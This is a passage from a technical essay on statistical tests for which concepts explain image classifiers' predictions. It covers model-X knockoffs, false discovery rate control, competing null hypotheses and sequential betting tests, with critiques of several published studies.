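An analyst can check the result by making knockoffs for rows the network has not seen and comparing the table before and after a swap. Besides the nearest-neighbour check, Romano and colleagues compare the covariance matrices, the maximum mean discrepancy and the energy distance, which measures how much farther apart rows from different groups are than rows from the same group. They tried the covariance check on Gaussian variables whose neighbours had a correlation of 0.5, using knockoffs made for a different correlation. The score was clearly worse unless the assumed correlation was very close to 0.5.

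These checks swap all the variables or a random half of them, which covers only a few of the possible swaps. They can also be too strict, since rough knockoffs sometimes control the FDR even when they fail the checks.

A more direct check is to keep the real concept values and replace the labels with artificial ones. The analyst then knows which concepts are null and can count false selections over many repetitions. Xu and colleagues ran a test of this kind.

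The result depends on the rule that generates the labels. In the example with two sparse concepts, the problem appears when the outcome follows the first concept. It does not appear when the outcome is pure noise with variance 1, because the sums for the null concept and its knockoff both have a variance of 1 per image. An analyst should therefore try several rules, including some in which the important concepts are active at the same time as null ones.

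### Repeated people and fixed models

The guarantee assumes that the rows of the data, here the images, are independent, so it can fail when images depend on one another, even if the knockoffs for each image are perfect. Romano and colleagues admit that they do not know how well this assumption fits their data on HIV samples. CelebA has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, all with the same recorded gender.

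Suppose a null concept is unrelated to the other concepts and stays constant across a person's 20 photographs, while its knockoff has new random noise in each. In the sum of products with the label, the person's 20 terms all have the same sign for the concept but partly cancel for the knockoff, so the concept's sum is typically √20, or about 4.5, times as large. The null concept would score higher than its knockoff in about 86 percent of datasets.

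The real effect should be smaller, because the concept values vary between photographs of the same person. Using one photograph per person would avoid the problem but leave only about 10,000 rows.

The choice of importance measure can also break the guarantee. One natural measure is the drop in a trained model's performance when one concept is replaced with its knockoff. *Semi-knockoffs* points out that this comparison lacks the required symmetry. The model was trained on the original concepts, so if it fit a chance pattern in a null concept, replacing that concept hurts performance on the training data. Null concepts then tend to get positive statistics.

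### Correlated concepts and lost power

Valid knockoffs can still have little power to detect concepts that predict the label. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 0.1, so the equicorrelated construction sets s = 0.2, and each knockoff has a correlation of 0.8 with its original. If the original predicts the label, its knockoff predicts it nearly as well. The regression may then give the two similar coefficients, leaving W close to zero.

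Such a pair also limits s for every other concept, because the equicorrelated construction uses the same s for all of them. The smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix can't be larger than that of any pair within it, so one pair with a correlation of 0.9 among 39 concepts limits s to at most 0.2 for all 39. Candès and colleagues warn that the smallest eigenvalue tends to become extremely small as the number of variables grows, which leaves the method with very low power.

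The semidefinite construction sets a separate s for each concept, but it can make s nearly zero for some concepts so that it can be larger for others. *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure* (2018) reports that s was far below 10⁻¹⁰ for a significant proportion of the variables. Their knockoffs were practically copies of the originals, so the filter could not discover those variables. In one constructed dataset, this happened to every variable with a real effect, and the power was zero. With a construction that maximises entropy, the filter found almost all of them.

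*Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* proves that power can fall to zero as the number of variables grows. This happens with the semidefinite construction when the variables are Gaussian and every pair has the same correlation of at least 0.5. A regression can then often fit the data equally well with knockoffs in place of originals, as in the earlier example of a label that depends on the difference between "beard" and "necktie". The result covers almost any importance measure, even one chosen with full knowledge of how the outcome arises. It assumes that the coefficients are random and centred on zero, and that the number of observations grows more slowly than roughly the square of the number of variables.

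The affected statistics are often large and negative. The filter treats large negative values as evidence of false selections, so a few of them can also prevent it from selecting other variables with clear effects.

The remedy is to choose s so that no variable can be reconstructed from the others and the knockoffs. One version, called minimum variance-based reconstructability, minimises

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j}, \tilde X)\right]}$$

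For the two concepts with a correlation of 0.9, this gives s ≈ 0.117. Each knockoff's correlation with its original rises from 0.8 to 0.88. But the other three columns now leave about 14 percent of each concept's variance unexplained, compared with none under the equicorrelated construction. In simulations with correlated variables, this choice often gave much higher power, and the semidefinite construction was never more than very slightly better.

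Better knockoffs cannot recover all the lost power. When two concepts have a correlation of 0.9, only 19 percent of each one's variance is not shared with the other, so even an ordinary regression without knockoffs would have standard errors 2.3 times as large as for uncorrelated concepts. The loss of power does not raise the FDR, but it makes a concept's absence from the list weak evidence against it when a highly correlated concept is also a candidate.

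### Averaging over several knockoff draws

Ren and Barber average scores over many runs so that the list depends less on the random knockoffs. These scores are a relaxed form of e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

The filter's scores have such a limit only on their total. The proof of the ordinary filter implies that the scores of all the null concepts add up to at most p on average, where p is the number of concepts. Averaging the scores over runs preserves this limit however strongly the runs depend on each other, and the limit is enough to bound the FDR.

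The target for the individual runs should be stricter than the final one. Suppose every run selects the same 20 important concepts out of 39, while the null concepts that are wrongly selected differ from run to run. With a target of 0.1 in each run, each run makes about 2.2 false selections, and an important concept scores about 39/2.2, or 18. The final rule at q = 0.1 requires a score of at least 39/(0.1 × 20) = 19.5, so the final list is empty. With a target of 0.05 in each run, the score is about 37 and all 20 concepts pass. Ren and Barber recommend half the final target, which worked well across their simulations.

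The procedure was tested on 1,840 HIV samples with 219 mutations, to find which mutations were linked to resistance against the drug lopinavir. The procedure and the ordinary filter were each run 50 times on the same data. With the ordinary filter, many mutations were selected in some runs and not in others. When each run averaged 100 knockoff draws, nearly every mutation was selected almost always or almost never.

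The averaged lists were shorter, but a comparison with a database of verified mutations suggested that the ordinary filter's extra selections included more false ones. In simulations with weak effects, averaging reduced power somewhat. The minimum of 1/q selections still applies with averaging.

Averaging over runs removes only the randomness of the knockoffs, so a new sample of images would still give a different list of concepts. The proof also requires valid knockoffs in every run. If a Gaussian approximation biases selection toward a null concept, it does so in every run, and averaging makes the error look stable.

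*Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs* (Thanasutives, Ke and Kawahara, 2026) uses averaged e-values to find the terms of physical equations in noisy data. The candidate terms, such as a quantity and its derivatives, correlate extremely strongly. A few false terms can survive the filter, so the method prunes the list in further steps. It recovered the exact set of terms in all five test equations, but Thanasutives and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the filter, not the pruning.

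The same caution applies to editing a list of concepts by hand. If 2 of 21 selected concepts are false and someone removes 11 true ones because they look odd, the false share rises from about 10 percent to 20 percent.

### A case: sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar's study, in which the filter selected 129 of 512 features of a language model at q = 0.1, has several of these problems. Enkhbayar describes the guarantee as "making no assumptions about feature independence or normality". The guarantee does not require independence, but in the paper's abstract Enkhbayar bases it on a Gaussian surrogate for the feature distribution.

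This surrogate fits poorly because some of the features are zero for most inputs. Second-order knockoffs failed for similarly sparse variables in simulations by Romano and colleagues. Enkhbayar does not report checking the knockoffs. A test with artificial labels would be easy to add, since the table of feature values already exists.

The covariance matrix is another source of error. Enkhbayar estimated its more than 131,000 distinct entries from 4,096 sentences, then applied the filter to the same sentences. The bound of Barber and colleagues assumes that the analyst fixed Q_j without using those data.

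The knockoffs may also have reduced the method's power. The algorithm uses the equicorrelated construction and centres the features but does not rescale them, so the same s applies to features with very different variances. If the smallest eigenvalue were 0.01, for example, a feature with variance 1 would have a correlation of 0.98 with its knockoff.

Enkhbayar cites a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.40 as evidence of a real signal. This is the mean W of the selected features, 0.363, divided by the mean absolute W of the rejected ones, 0.067. But the filter selected the features for having a large W, so the ratio would be high even without a signal. If all 512 statistics were Gaussian noise around zero and someone picked the largest quarter, the ratio would be about 2. If the lasso also set half of the statistics to exactly zero, it would be about 3. Enkhbayar treats 2 to 3 as the usual threshold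 for a meaningful result.

The second measure of separation, Cohen's d, is even less informative. It divides the difference between the two group means by a typical standard deviation within the groups. Enkhbayar reports a value of 1.79, but comparing the largest quarter of values drawn from Gaussian noise with the rest gives about 2.7. A fairer test would select features on one half of the sentences and compare their statistics on the other half.

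The classifier's accuracy of 77.4 percent has a similar weakness, because it comes from the sentences used to fit the classifier.

Enkhbayar chose the 512 candidate features without looking at the labels, which does not bias the test. But each null hypothesis conditions only on the other 511 candidates, so a feature may be selected just because it is correlated with one of the 32,256 features left out.

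Enkhbayar also suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". That would mean at most 12 false positives in this list, but even with perfect knockoffs, FDR control limits only the average proportion of false positives over repetitions.

All the results come from one random seed. With 129 selections at q = 0.1, the threshold rule allows at most 11 features with a W of −0.158 or below, because a twelfth would raise the estimated false share above the target at that threshold. Another draw of the knockoffs could therefore have produced a noticeably different list. Averaging over 50 or 100 draws would show which of the 129 features depend on the seed.

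## Does the certificate describe the classifier or the data?

The procedure of Xu and colleagues certifies a relation in the data. It regresses the recorded label Y on the concept values, using neither the classifier's prediction Ŷ nor its linear head. Replacing every coefficient of the head with a random number would ruin the classifier, but the filter would still select the same concepts for the same images, labels and knockoffs. The extractor φ is the only part of the classifier that affects the selection, because it produces the concept values.

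Yet Xu and colleagues set out to explain a classifier's decisions. When the filter selected "young" and "blond hair", they suggested that these concepts might matter to the model. The test cannot support this, because a large W for "young" is evidence that youth, as φ measures it, helps to predict the gender recorded in CelebA. The classifier may well have learned the same relation, since it was trained on labels from the same collection, but an analyst has to check that separately.

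### What the head's weights show without a test

A linear head uses a concept exactly when the concept's weight is not zero, so this is easy to check. Xu and colleagues object that noise and correlations also affect the weights. That is a reason to doubt that a weight reflects a real relation between the concept and the label, but the head still multiplies the concept's value by that weight in every image.

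Suppose hats don't help predict gender once the other concepts are known, and someone trains the head on 400 photographs. The random error of a weight is then very roughly 1/√400 = 0.05, so a weight of 0.1 for "wearing hat" would not be unusual. If a photograph's hat value is two standard deviations above average, the hat adds 0.2 to the score, which decides the prediction when the other concepts leave the score close to the boundary. The filter, run on 100,000 other photographs, would probably leave hats off the list, which is correct for the label but omits the concept that decided this prediction.

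The test adds information about where a concept's weight comes from. A concept the test selects probably helps predict the label in new images from the same source, while the weight of a concept it doesn't select may reflect only noise in the training data.

| | Filter selects the concept | Filter does not select the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Weight is not zero | The classifier uses the concept, and there is evidence that it helps to predict the label | The classifier uses the concept, perhaps because of noise in the training data |
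| Weight is zero | There is evidence that the concept helps to predict the label, but the classifier ignores it | The classifier ignores the concept, and there is no evidence that it would help |

Low power can also explain an empty entry in the right-hand column, so an unselected concept with a large weight is worth rechecking before anyone attributes the result to noise.

An analyst can also refit the head on the selected concepts alone, as Xu and colleagues did to measure accuracy. Every concept the new head uses is then on the certified list. But the list still describes the label, and the refitted head is a different classifier from the original.

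### Shortcuts count as discoveries

Xu and colleagues' opening example of a false positive is an explanation that attributes the classification of a horse photograph to its background. Their procedure could easily certify that background. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show horses, and a pasture appears in 80 percent of these and 20 percent of the others. The extractor detects a mane in 90 percent of the horse photographs and, wrongly, in 10 percent of the others. Within each class, pastures and detected manes are independent.

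Among photographs with no detected mane, 31 percent of those with a pasture show a horse, compared with 3 percent of those without one. "Pasture" therefore adds information about the label, and selecting it is a correct discovery whether or not the classifier uses pastures. If the mane detector made no errors, "pasture" would be null. Whether a shortcut counts as null thus depends partly on how accurately the extractor measures the other concepts.

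The result is also specific to the images tested. In photographs taken inside stables, pastures would not predict horses, and the filter could return a different list of concepts for the same classifier. In the earlier example of the hospital whose X-rays carry a corner marker, the marker could pass the test even if the model had never seen one in training.

For some purposes, an analyst wants a certificate that describes the data. A list of concepts that predict the label shows which shortcuts any model trained on the dataset could learn.

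### A counterexample to Theorem 2

Theorem 2 defines a concept as null if its least-squares coefficient is zero, but Candès and colleagues proved their bound for a different null hypothesis, conditional independence. Their proof requires the sign of W to be a fair coin flip for every null concept, and a concept with a zero coefficient can violate this.

The following counterexample is an original calculation, not a published result. Let Z be the brightness of a photograph, with a standard normal distribution, and let Y = Z² − 1 measure how badly exposed the photograph is. Very dark and very bright photographs both get high values. The coefficient in Theorem 2 is

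$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[ZY]}{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]} = \mathbb{E}[Z^3] - \mathbb{E}[Z] = 0$$

so brightness is null, although it determines Y completely.

With only one concept, an independent standard normal variable Z̃ is a perfect knockoff. The regression in effect compares two sums over the images, one of the products ZY and one of the products Z̃Y. Both products are zero on average, but their variances differ:

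$$\text{Var}(ZY) = \mathbb{E}[Z^6] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[Z^4] + \mathbb{E}[Z^2] = 15 - 6 + 1 = 10$$

$$\text{Var}(\tilde Z Y) = \mathbb{E}[\tilde Z^2]\;\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = 1 \times 2 = 2$$

In a large dataset the two sums are approximately Gaussian and independent. If the lasso penalty is small enough not to set both coefficients to zero, then

$$\Pr(W > 0) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{10}{2}} \approx 0.73$$

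A fair coin would give 0.5.

One concept cannot push the false discovery rate above its target, because the filter needs at least 1/q selections, but three can. Take three independent standard normal concepts and let

$$Y = (Z_1^2 - 1)(Z_2^2 - 1)(Z_3^2 - 1)$$

All three coefficients are zero. The variances are now 40 for each original and 8 for each knockoff, so each W is again positive with probability 0.73. In large samples, the three signs are independent. With q = 1/3, the filter selects all three concepts if every W is positive and otherwise selects nothing. It therefore selects the concepts in 0.73³, or about 39 percent, of runs. Under Theorem 2 every such selection is false, so the false discovery rate is about 39 percent, above the 33 percent limit set by q.

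A yes-or-no label can have the same effect. If Y is 1 when all three concepts have absolute values above 2, and 0 otherwise, the rate approaches 42 percent as the sample grows.

These examples use exact knockoffs and meet the theorem's other stated condition, so a valid proof needs a further assumption. Xu and colleagues leave their proof to supplementary material, but they write in the main text that their procedure "implicitly supposes the existence of the underlying linear model" between the concept values and the label, which may be that assumption. If the label Y is a weighted sum of the concepts plus independent noise, a concept's coefficient is zero exactly when that concept is conditionally independent of Y, and the bound follows from the result of Candès and colleagues.

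A class label cannot fit that model exactly when the concept values are continuous. Their weighted sum plus independent noise would take a continuous range of values, but a gender label in CelebA takes only two. For a yes-or-no label, it would be enough for the probability of "male" to be a linear function of the concept values, since this probability determines the label's distribution. That may be a fair approximation in some datasets, but it is an assumption about the label, and the model-X approach was designed to avoid such assumptions.

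### When the two nulls agree

Bühlmann and van de Geer (2015), in *High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models*, study what least-squares coefficients mean when the true relation is not linear. They prove that if the variables are jointly Gaussian, a non-zero coefficient implies that the outcome depends on that variable. The converse is false, since in one of their examples two variables affect the outcome only through the sine of π times their product, and both get a coefficient of zero. A third variable enters through a square, as brightness does in the exposure example, but the term is 4 times the square of the variable's distance from 0.5. Because this curve is centred on 0.5 instead of 0, the variable gets a coefficient of −4.

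Shifting the data can have the same effect as shifting the curve. If the average brightness in the exposure example were 1 instead of 0, the formula in Theorem 2 would give a coefficient of 1.5, and brightness would no longer be null. Under the conditional independence definition, brightness is important in both datasets, because that definition depends only on how the outcome varies with the concepts.

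For Gaussian concepts, the two definitions agree when the outcome depends on the concepts only through one weighted sum, η = θᵀz, and the expected outcome always rises with η. This can be derived in two steps. For Gaussian concepts with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the average of z at a given η is Σθ · η/Var(η). Substituting this into the formula for the coefficients gives

$$\beta_\phi = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[zY] = \theta \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[\eta Y]}{\text{Var}(\eta)}$$

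The fraction is a single positive number, so β_φ and θ have zeros in the same places. A concept is conditionally independent of the outcome exactly when its entry in θ is zero, provided no concept is predictable from the others. In the exposure example, however, the expected outcome first falls and then rises with brightness, and the fraction is zero.

Xu and colleagues' experiment with artificial labels comes close to this case. Their rule makes a label of 1 more likely as a weighted sum of the concepts increases, and VAE training pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution. With ten important concepts, each with a coefficient of 0.05 or −0.05, the fraction is about 0.39, so the least-squares coefficients would be about 0.02 or −0.02. Coefficients that are zero in the rule would stay zero.

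The experiment therefore could not reveal the gap in Theorem 2. For CBM concepts, which are not Gaussian, Xu and colleagues used the coefficients in the labelling rule to count errors, and these coefficients match conditional independence whatever the distribution of the concepts. The low error rates support the bound that Candès and colleagues proved. A more demanding experiment would include labels that depend on how far a concept is from its average.

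The gap may matter little for gender in CelebA. After the hyperbolic tangent, many CBM values should lie near −1 or 1, so their squares are close to 1. For uncorrelated concepts that take only the values −1 and 1, ZY and Z̃Y have the same variance, and the excess of positive signs seen in the exposure example disappears. VAE latents are not concentrated near two values in this way, so the excess can remain.

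An analyst can test the least-squares coefficients themselves without knockoffs. In the exposure example, the usual formula gives a variance of 2 when the true value is 10, so a nominal 5 percent test would reject in about 38 percent of large datasets. Bühlmann and van de Geer instead estimate the variance from the products of residuals and concept values, which gives valid tests for individual coefficients in large samples even if the linear model is wrong. The analyst would then need a procedure that controls the false discovery rate using the resulting p-values.

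### How the null hypotheses relate

The two definitions belong to a larger family. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explain what it means for a variable to be unimportant under several definitions, and when those definitions agree.

| Null hypothesis | A concept is unimportant if | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | the outcome is independent of it | screening concepts one at a time |
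| Conditional | the outcome is independent of it, given the other concepts | model-X knockoffs |
| Risk-based | the best predictor of a chosen type does equally well without it | Theorem 2, for linear predictors and squared error |
| Functional | changing it never changes the output of the prediction formula | a zero weight in the linear head |
| Causal | setting it to different values leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged | interventions |

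If a concept is independent of all the others, being conditionally null implies being marginally null. The reverse can fail even then, as in the earlier example of a label that is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present.

The conditional and risk-based nulls agree if the chosen type of predictor is flexible enough to represent the true distribution of the outcome, and the measure of error is lowest only when the predictor matches that whole distribution. Linear predictors often aren't flexible enough. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, Z₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, Z₂ = Z₁², and Y = Z₂. Z₂ adds nothing once Z₁ is known, so it is conditionally null, but a linear model still relies on it, with a coefficient of 1. The filter could never select Z₂, because any valid knockoff of it would have to be an exact copy. Here the mismatch leads to a missed concept under Theorem 2, whereas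 in the exposure example it leads to false selections.

A concept can also be conditionally null and still have a causal effect. Suppose sunlight makes people squint, and annotators mark a face as angry only because of the squint. Once squinting is known, sunlight doesn't help predict the annotation, but changing the sunlight would still change it. Xu and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe a null concept as one with no direct or indirect effect, whether "effect" means a causal effect or an association.

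According to *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing* (2022), the null hypothesis of a conditional independence test means "no causal effect" when the tested variable is a treatment and the other variables include every confounder (a common cause of treatment and outcome). Concepts in photographs rarely meet these conditions. Lipstick predicts the gender recorded in CelebA because gender influences who wears lipstick, and painting lipstick onto a man's photograph would not change his recorded gender.

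The CelebA experiment is better suited to finding proxies. Raskutti and colleagues describe a proxy test, which checks whether a feature carries information about a protected attribute, such as gender, that the other features lack. With gender as the label, the filter runs this test on all 39 concepts. A developer could use the resulting list to see which concepts might reveal gender to a model that is supposed to ignore it.

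The conditional and functional nulls coincide when the outcome is an exact function of the concepts and no concept is determined by the others, under some further regularity conditions. The recorded gender is not an exact function of the 39 concept values, since two people with nearly identical values can have different labels. A linear head's score is an exact function of them, so a concept is conditionally important for the score, though not necessarily for the label, exactly when the head uses it.

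## Can the test be run on the classifier's own predictions?

The knockoff filter could run without modification on the classifier's prediction Ŷ instead of the recorded label Y, because the model-X guarantee covers any outcome as long as the analyst makes the knockoffs from the concept values alone. It would not need labelled images, since the classifier gives a prediction for any photograph. Teneggi and Sulam test predictions with a different procedure, which examines one concept at a time and can also explain a single image.

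The classifier is fixed and need not be a concept bottleneck model (CBM). An encoder turns an image into an embedding h, a vector of several hundred numbers, and a function g computes the score ŷ for one class, such as "dog", from h. Each concept is a direction c_j in the same space, for example a CAV or CLIP's encoding of the word "tail", and its value for an image is z_j = c_j · h. The user chooses the concepts, typically about 20. This method doesn't change the classifier or its accuracy, whereas a post-hoc CBM would train a new linear head on the concept values.

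### Three null hypotheses

| Null hypothesis | "Tail" is unimportant for the score "dog" if |
|---|---|
| Global: Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | its value tells nothing about the score |
| Global conditional: Ŷ ⊥ Z_j given Z₋ⱼ | its value tells nothing more about the score once the other listed concepts are known |
| Local conditional | its value in one particular photograph does not shift the scores of comparable images |

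The local version needs a definition of "comparable". Take a photograph with concept values z and a set S of other concepts, say "paws" alone. Draw embeddings of images that have the photograph's value for "paws", and compute their scores. Then draw embeddings that match the photograph on both "paws" and "tail". The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores have the same distribution:

$$g(\tilde H_{S \cup \{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} g(\tilde H_S)$$

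where H̃_S is a random embedding with the photograph's values for the concepts in S. The answer depends on S, and with 14 concepts there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets for each concept. Teneggi and Sulam therefore average over random sets of a fixed size.

### Orthogonal does not mean independent

Even if g is linear, so that ŷ = w · h, checking whether the concept's direction is orthogonal to w can't replace the test. Teneggi and Sulam prove that orthogonality neither implies nor is implied by independence between the concept and the score.

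In the earlier example, a layer has one activation for beards and one for neckties. If the score equals the beard activation, then w = (1, 0), which is orthogonal to the "necktie" direction, (0, 1). But men with neckties often have beards in these photographs, so the necktie activation still helps to predict the score.

Conversely, suppose the second activation h₂ equals −h₁ + e, where e is noise independent of h₁. A concept with direction (1, 1) then has the value h₁ + h₂ = e, which is independent of the class score h₁. TCAV would still give this concept the highest possible score, because the dot product of its direction with w is 1, so a step along that direction raises the class score for every image.

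Orthogonality describes what a step in the embedding would do to the score. Independence also depends on which embeddings occur in the data.

### The conditional randomization test

To test the conditional null, Teneggi and Sulam build on the conditional randomization test of Candès and colleagues. The analyst replaces one concept's value in each image with a random draw from that concept's distribution given the other concepts, without looking at Ŷ. If the concept is null, the modified data have the same distribution as the original data.

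In its original form, the test computes a statistic T on the real data, such as the size of a regression coefficient, and again on K datasets with fresh replacements. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde T_k \ge T\}}{K + 1}$$

The p-value for a concept can't be smaller than 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of replacement datasets for that concept. With 20 concepts and a Bonferroni correction at 5 percent, a concept needs a p-value of at most 0.0025 to be significant, which requires at least 399 replacement datasets per concept.

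The replacements are easier to make than knockoffs. Each test changes only one concept, so the replacement for "beard" does not have to fit the replacement for "necktie".

### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam avoid the repeated datasets by processing the images one after another as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, which changes with every image:

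$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t\,\kappa_t)$$

Here v_t is the fraction of wealth the bettor stakes, and κ_t is the payoff, between −1 and 1. The bettor must choose v_t before seeing the image.

To compute the payoff, the analyst draws a single replacement z̃_j for the concept value and compares the real triple (ŷ, z_j, z₋ⱼ) with the altered triple (ŷ, z̃_j, z₋ⱼ):

$$\kappa_t = \tanh\left(\rho_t(\hat y, z_j, z_{-j}) - \rho_t(\hat y, \tilde z_j, z_{-j})\right)$$

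The function ρ_t measures how much more a triple resembles the real triples from earlier images than the altered ones. The payoff is positive when ρ_t is higher for the real triple than for its altered version. For a null concept, the real and altered triples are interchangeable, so positive and negative payoffs of the same size are equally likely and the game is fair.

In a fair game, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the bettor always stakes half the current wealth and the payoff is 0.2, the wealth grows by 10 percent per image and passes 20 after 32 images. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 62 images. For a null concept with payoffs of 0.2 and −0.2, the wealth is multiplied by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so on average it stays the same.

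The marginal test swaps the concept values of two consecutive images, which breaks any link between concept and score. It does not need a model of the concepts.

The 5 percent limit holds at every moment, so an analyst may check the wealth after each image and add more images if the evidence is inconclusive. Ordinary p-values do not generally allow this, as Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*.

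### From single tests to a list

To limit the false discovery rate over m concepts, Teneggi and Sulam raise the required wealth. The first concept selected must reach m/α, the second m/(2α), and the s-th m/(αs). With m = 20 and α = 0.05, these thresholds are 400, 200, 133, 100, down to 20 for the last concept. This procedure can select a single concept, whereas the knockoff filter at q = 0.05 would have to select all 20 or none.

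The bound comes from a lemma about e-values, and the bettor's wealth is an e-value. The lemma holds however strongly the tests depend on each other, and it permits a list of k concepts if each has an e-value of at least m/(αk). The algorithm is stricter because it stops if no concept's wealth reaches 400. Ten concepts with a peak wealth of 100 each would meet the lemma's requirement of 40 for k = 10, but the algorithm would select none of them.

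The algorithm is also too lenient, because it can select a concept for a past peak in its wealth (this is an original observation, not a published result). The lemma applies to a null concept's wealth at a time chosen without looking ahead. Suppose "paws" reaches 200 after 50 images and then falls back to 5, and "tail" reaches 400 after 300 images. The algorithm lists "tail" first, and then adds "paws" because of its earlier peak. A peak picked out afterwards is not an e-value, but the probability of reaching each threshold is still limited, which gives a bound of 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20), or about 18 percent instead of 5. Applying the lemma to every concept's wealth after the same fixed number of images would restore the 5 percent bound.

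### Results on digits, animals and birds

Teneggi and Sulam first tested a network on images in which they knew how the concepts were related. Each image was a grid of coloured handwritten digits, and the network counted the digits of each kind with more than 99 percent accuracy. The number of red threes depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives. The number of blue zeros affected the number of red threes only through the number of green fives, and the numbers of blue twos and purple sevens were unrelated to it.

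Over 100 repetitions, the tests gave the expected results for the predicted number of red threes. The marginal test's error rate stayed at or below 5 percent for blue twos and purple sevens, as did the conditional test's for blue zeros. The local test found green fives important only in images that contained orange threes, which matches the rule used to generate the images. With only 100 images, however, the conditional test ranked blue twos above green fives.

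They explained eight models that match images with text, such as CLIP, using AwA2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species that lists attributes for each species. For each of ten species, they tested ten attributes that the species has and ten that it lacks. They treated the ten highest-ranked attributes as important and compared them with the species' listed attributes using the f1 score, which combines the share of selected attributes that are correct with the share of correct attributes that were selected.

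| Method | f1 score on AwA2 | Agreement of rankings between models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal test | 0.65 | 0.50 | 99.5% |
| Conditional test | 0.57 | 0.46 | 99.5% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 0.53 | 0.36 | 95.1% |

Ten attributes picked at random from the 20 would score 0.5 on average, so the conditional test and the post-hoc CBM were only slightly better than chance. The annotations are also a doubtful standard, because they record what an animal looks like rather than what the classifier uses. "Stripes" counts as a wrong answer for horses, although a lack of stripes could well help a classifier tell a horse from a zebra. Because the comparison always took the top ten attributes, it did not check the false discovery rate.

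The local test did much better on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with detailed annotations. For each of 100 photographs, Teneggi and Sulam tested seven attributes that were visible and typical of the species, and seven absent ones chosen at random. The f1 score was 0.93 when they conditioned on one or two other concepts and 0.88 when they conditioned on four. They used the human annotations as concept values, so these scores exclude errors a model would make in recognising the attributes.

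The choice of attributes probably made the task easier. If 5 percent of birds have an orange bill, restricting the comparison to those birds leaves a few species and changes the scores a lot, while restricting it to the other 95 percent changes them little. A typical visible attribute would therefore tend to pass the test, and a rare absent one would tend to fail, even if the classifier used neither.

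A third dataset, Imagenette, has no concept annotations. In one example from it, the local test identified "fishing" as important for a photograph of a dog in water, although the concept may not matter globally for the class "English springer", a breed of dog.

### Compared with knockoffs

| | Knockoff filter | Betting tests |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | knockoffs of all concepts, exchangeable under every swap | replacements for one concept at a time, or embeddings for the local test |
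| Computation | one regression for all concepts | a separate test for each concept, with a cost that grows at least with the square of the number of images used |
| Shortest non-empty list | 1/q concepts | one concept |
| Ranking | by the size of W | by the number of images needed to reject |
| Single photographs | no | yes |

The ranking by rejection time has no theoretical guarantee so far, although stronger dependence led to faster rejection in the simulations. The ranking also doesn't measure how much a concept would change the score. If two concepts on the list nearly coincide, the conditional test needs many images to reject either one, however strong their common influence. Likewise, W would be small for both.

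Both methods depend on knowing how the concepts vary together. In the digit experiment, Teneggi and Sulam could draw from the true conditional distributions. For the photographs in AwA2 and Imagenette, they estimated the distribution of a concept from training images with similar values for the other concepts, weighted so that effectively 2,000 images contributed. That is about a fifth of Imagenette's 9,469 training images. With such a loose match, a replacement for "necktie" loses part of its correlation with "beard", and the test may count this loss as evidence that a null concept matters. Teneggi and Sulam did not measure how often this happened in the experiments on photographs.

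As with knockoffs, the usual bounds on the resulting error are pessimistic because they must hold for every possible statistic. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues derive tighter bounds for tests based on a model's prediction error.

### Why every test needs an assumption

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful conditional independence test can do without knowledge of the distributions. At any sample size, if a test rejects with a probability of at most 5 percent for every continuous distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, it also rejects with a probability of at most 5 percent for every continuous distribution that violates it. Such a test is no more likely to detect a violation than one that ignores the data and rejects at random 5 percent of the time.

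A number can hold information in its later digits that a test misses. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*. Let D be the thirtieth decimal place of C, and let A and B each be D plus separate noise. A and B are strongly correlated and appear unrelated to C. But C determines D, so A and B are independent given C. A test that doesn't check the thirtieth decimal place would wrongly reject the null hypothesis. Shah and Peters show that for every real dependence, there is a distribution of this kind that the test practically can't distinguish from it. If the test avoids false rejections on that distribution, it loses its power to detect the real dependence.

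The theorem requires continuous conditioning variables. With yes-or-no annotations, an analyst could in principle compare only photographs that agree on all the other concepts. But 38 such concepts have about 275 billion possible combinations, so few photographs in CelebA would have an exact match.

Knockoffs and the conditional randomization test can work because knowing the distribution of a concept given the others also avoids the impossibility. He and colleagues trace the false rejections of a common family of tests to errors in estimating such conditional distributions. Ordinary estimation errors are enough to cause these false rejections, even without hidden digits.

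### Regression residuals and clusters of units

Shah and Peters propose a test that replaces the full conditional distribution with two regressions. One predicts the concept from the other concepts, and the other predicts the outcome from them. Multiply the two prediction errors for each image, and call the product R. The generalised covariance measure is

$$T = \sqrt{n}\;\frac{\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

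For a null concept, T is approximately standard normal in large samples if the regressions are accurate enough. The main condition is that the product of their mean squared errors is much smaller than 1/n.

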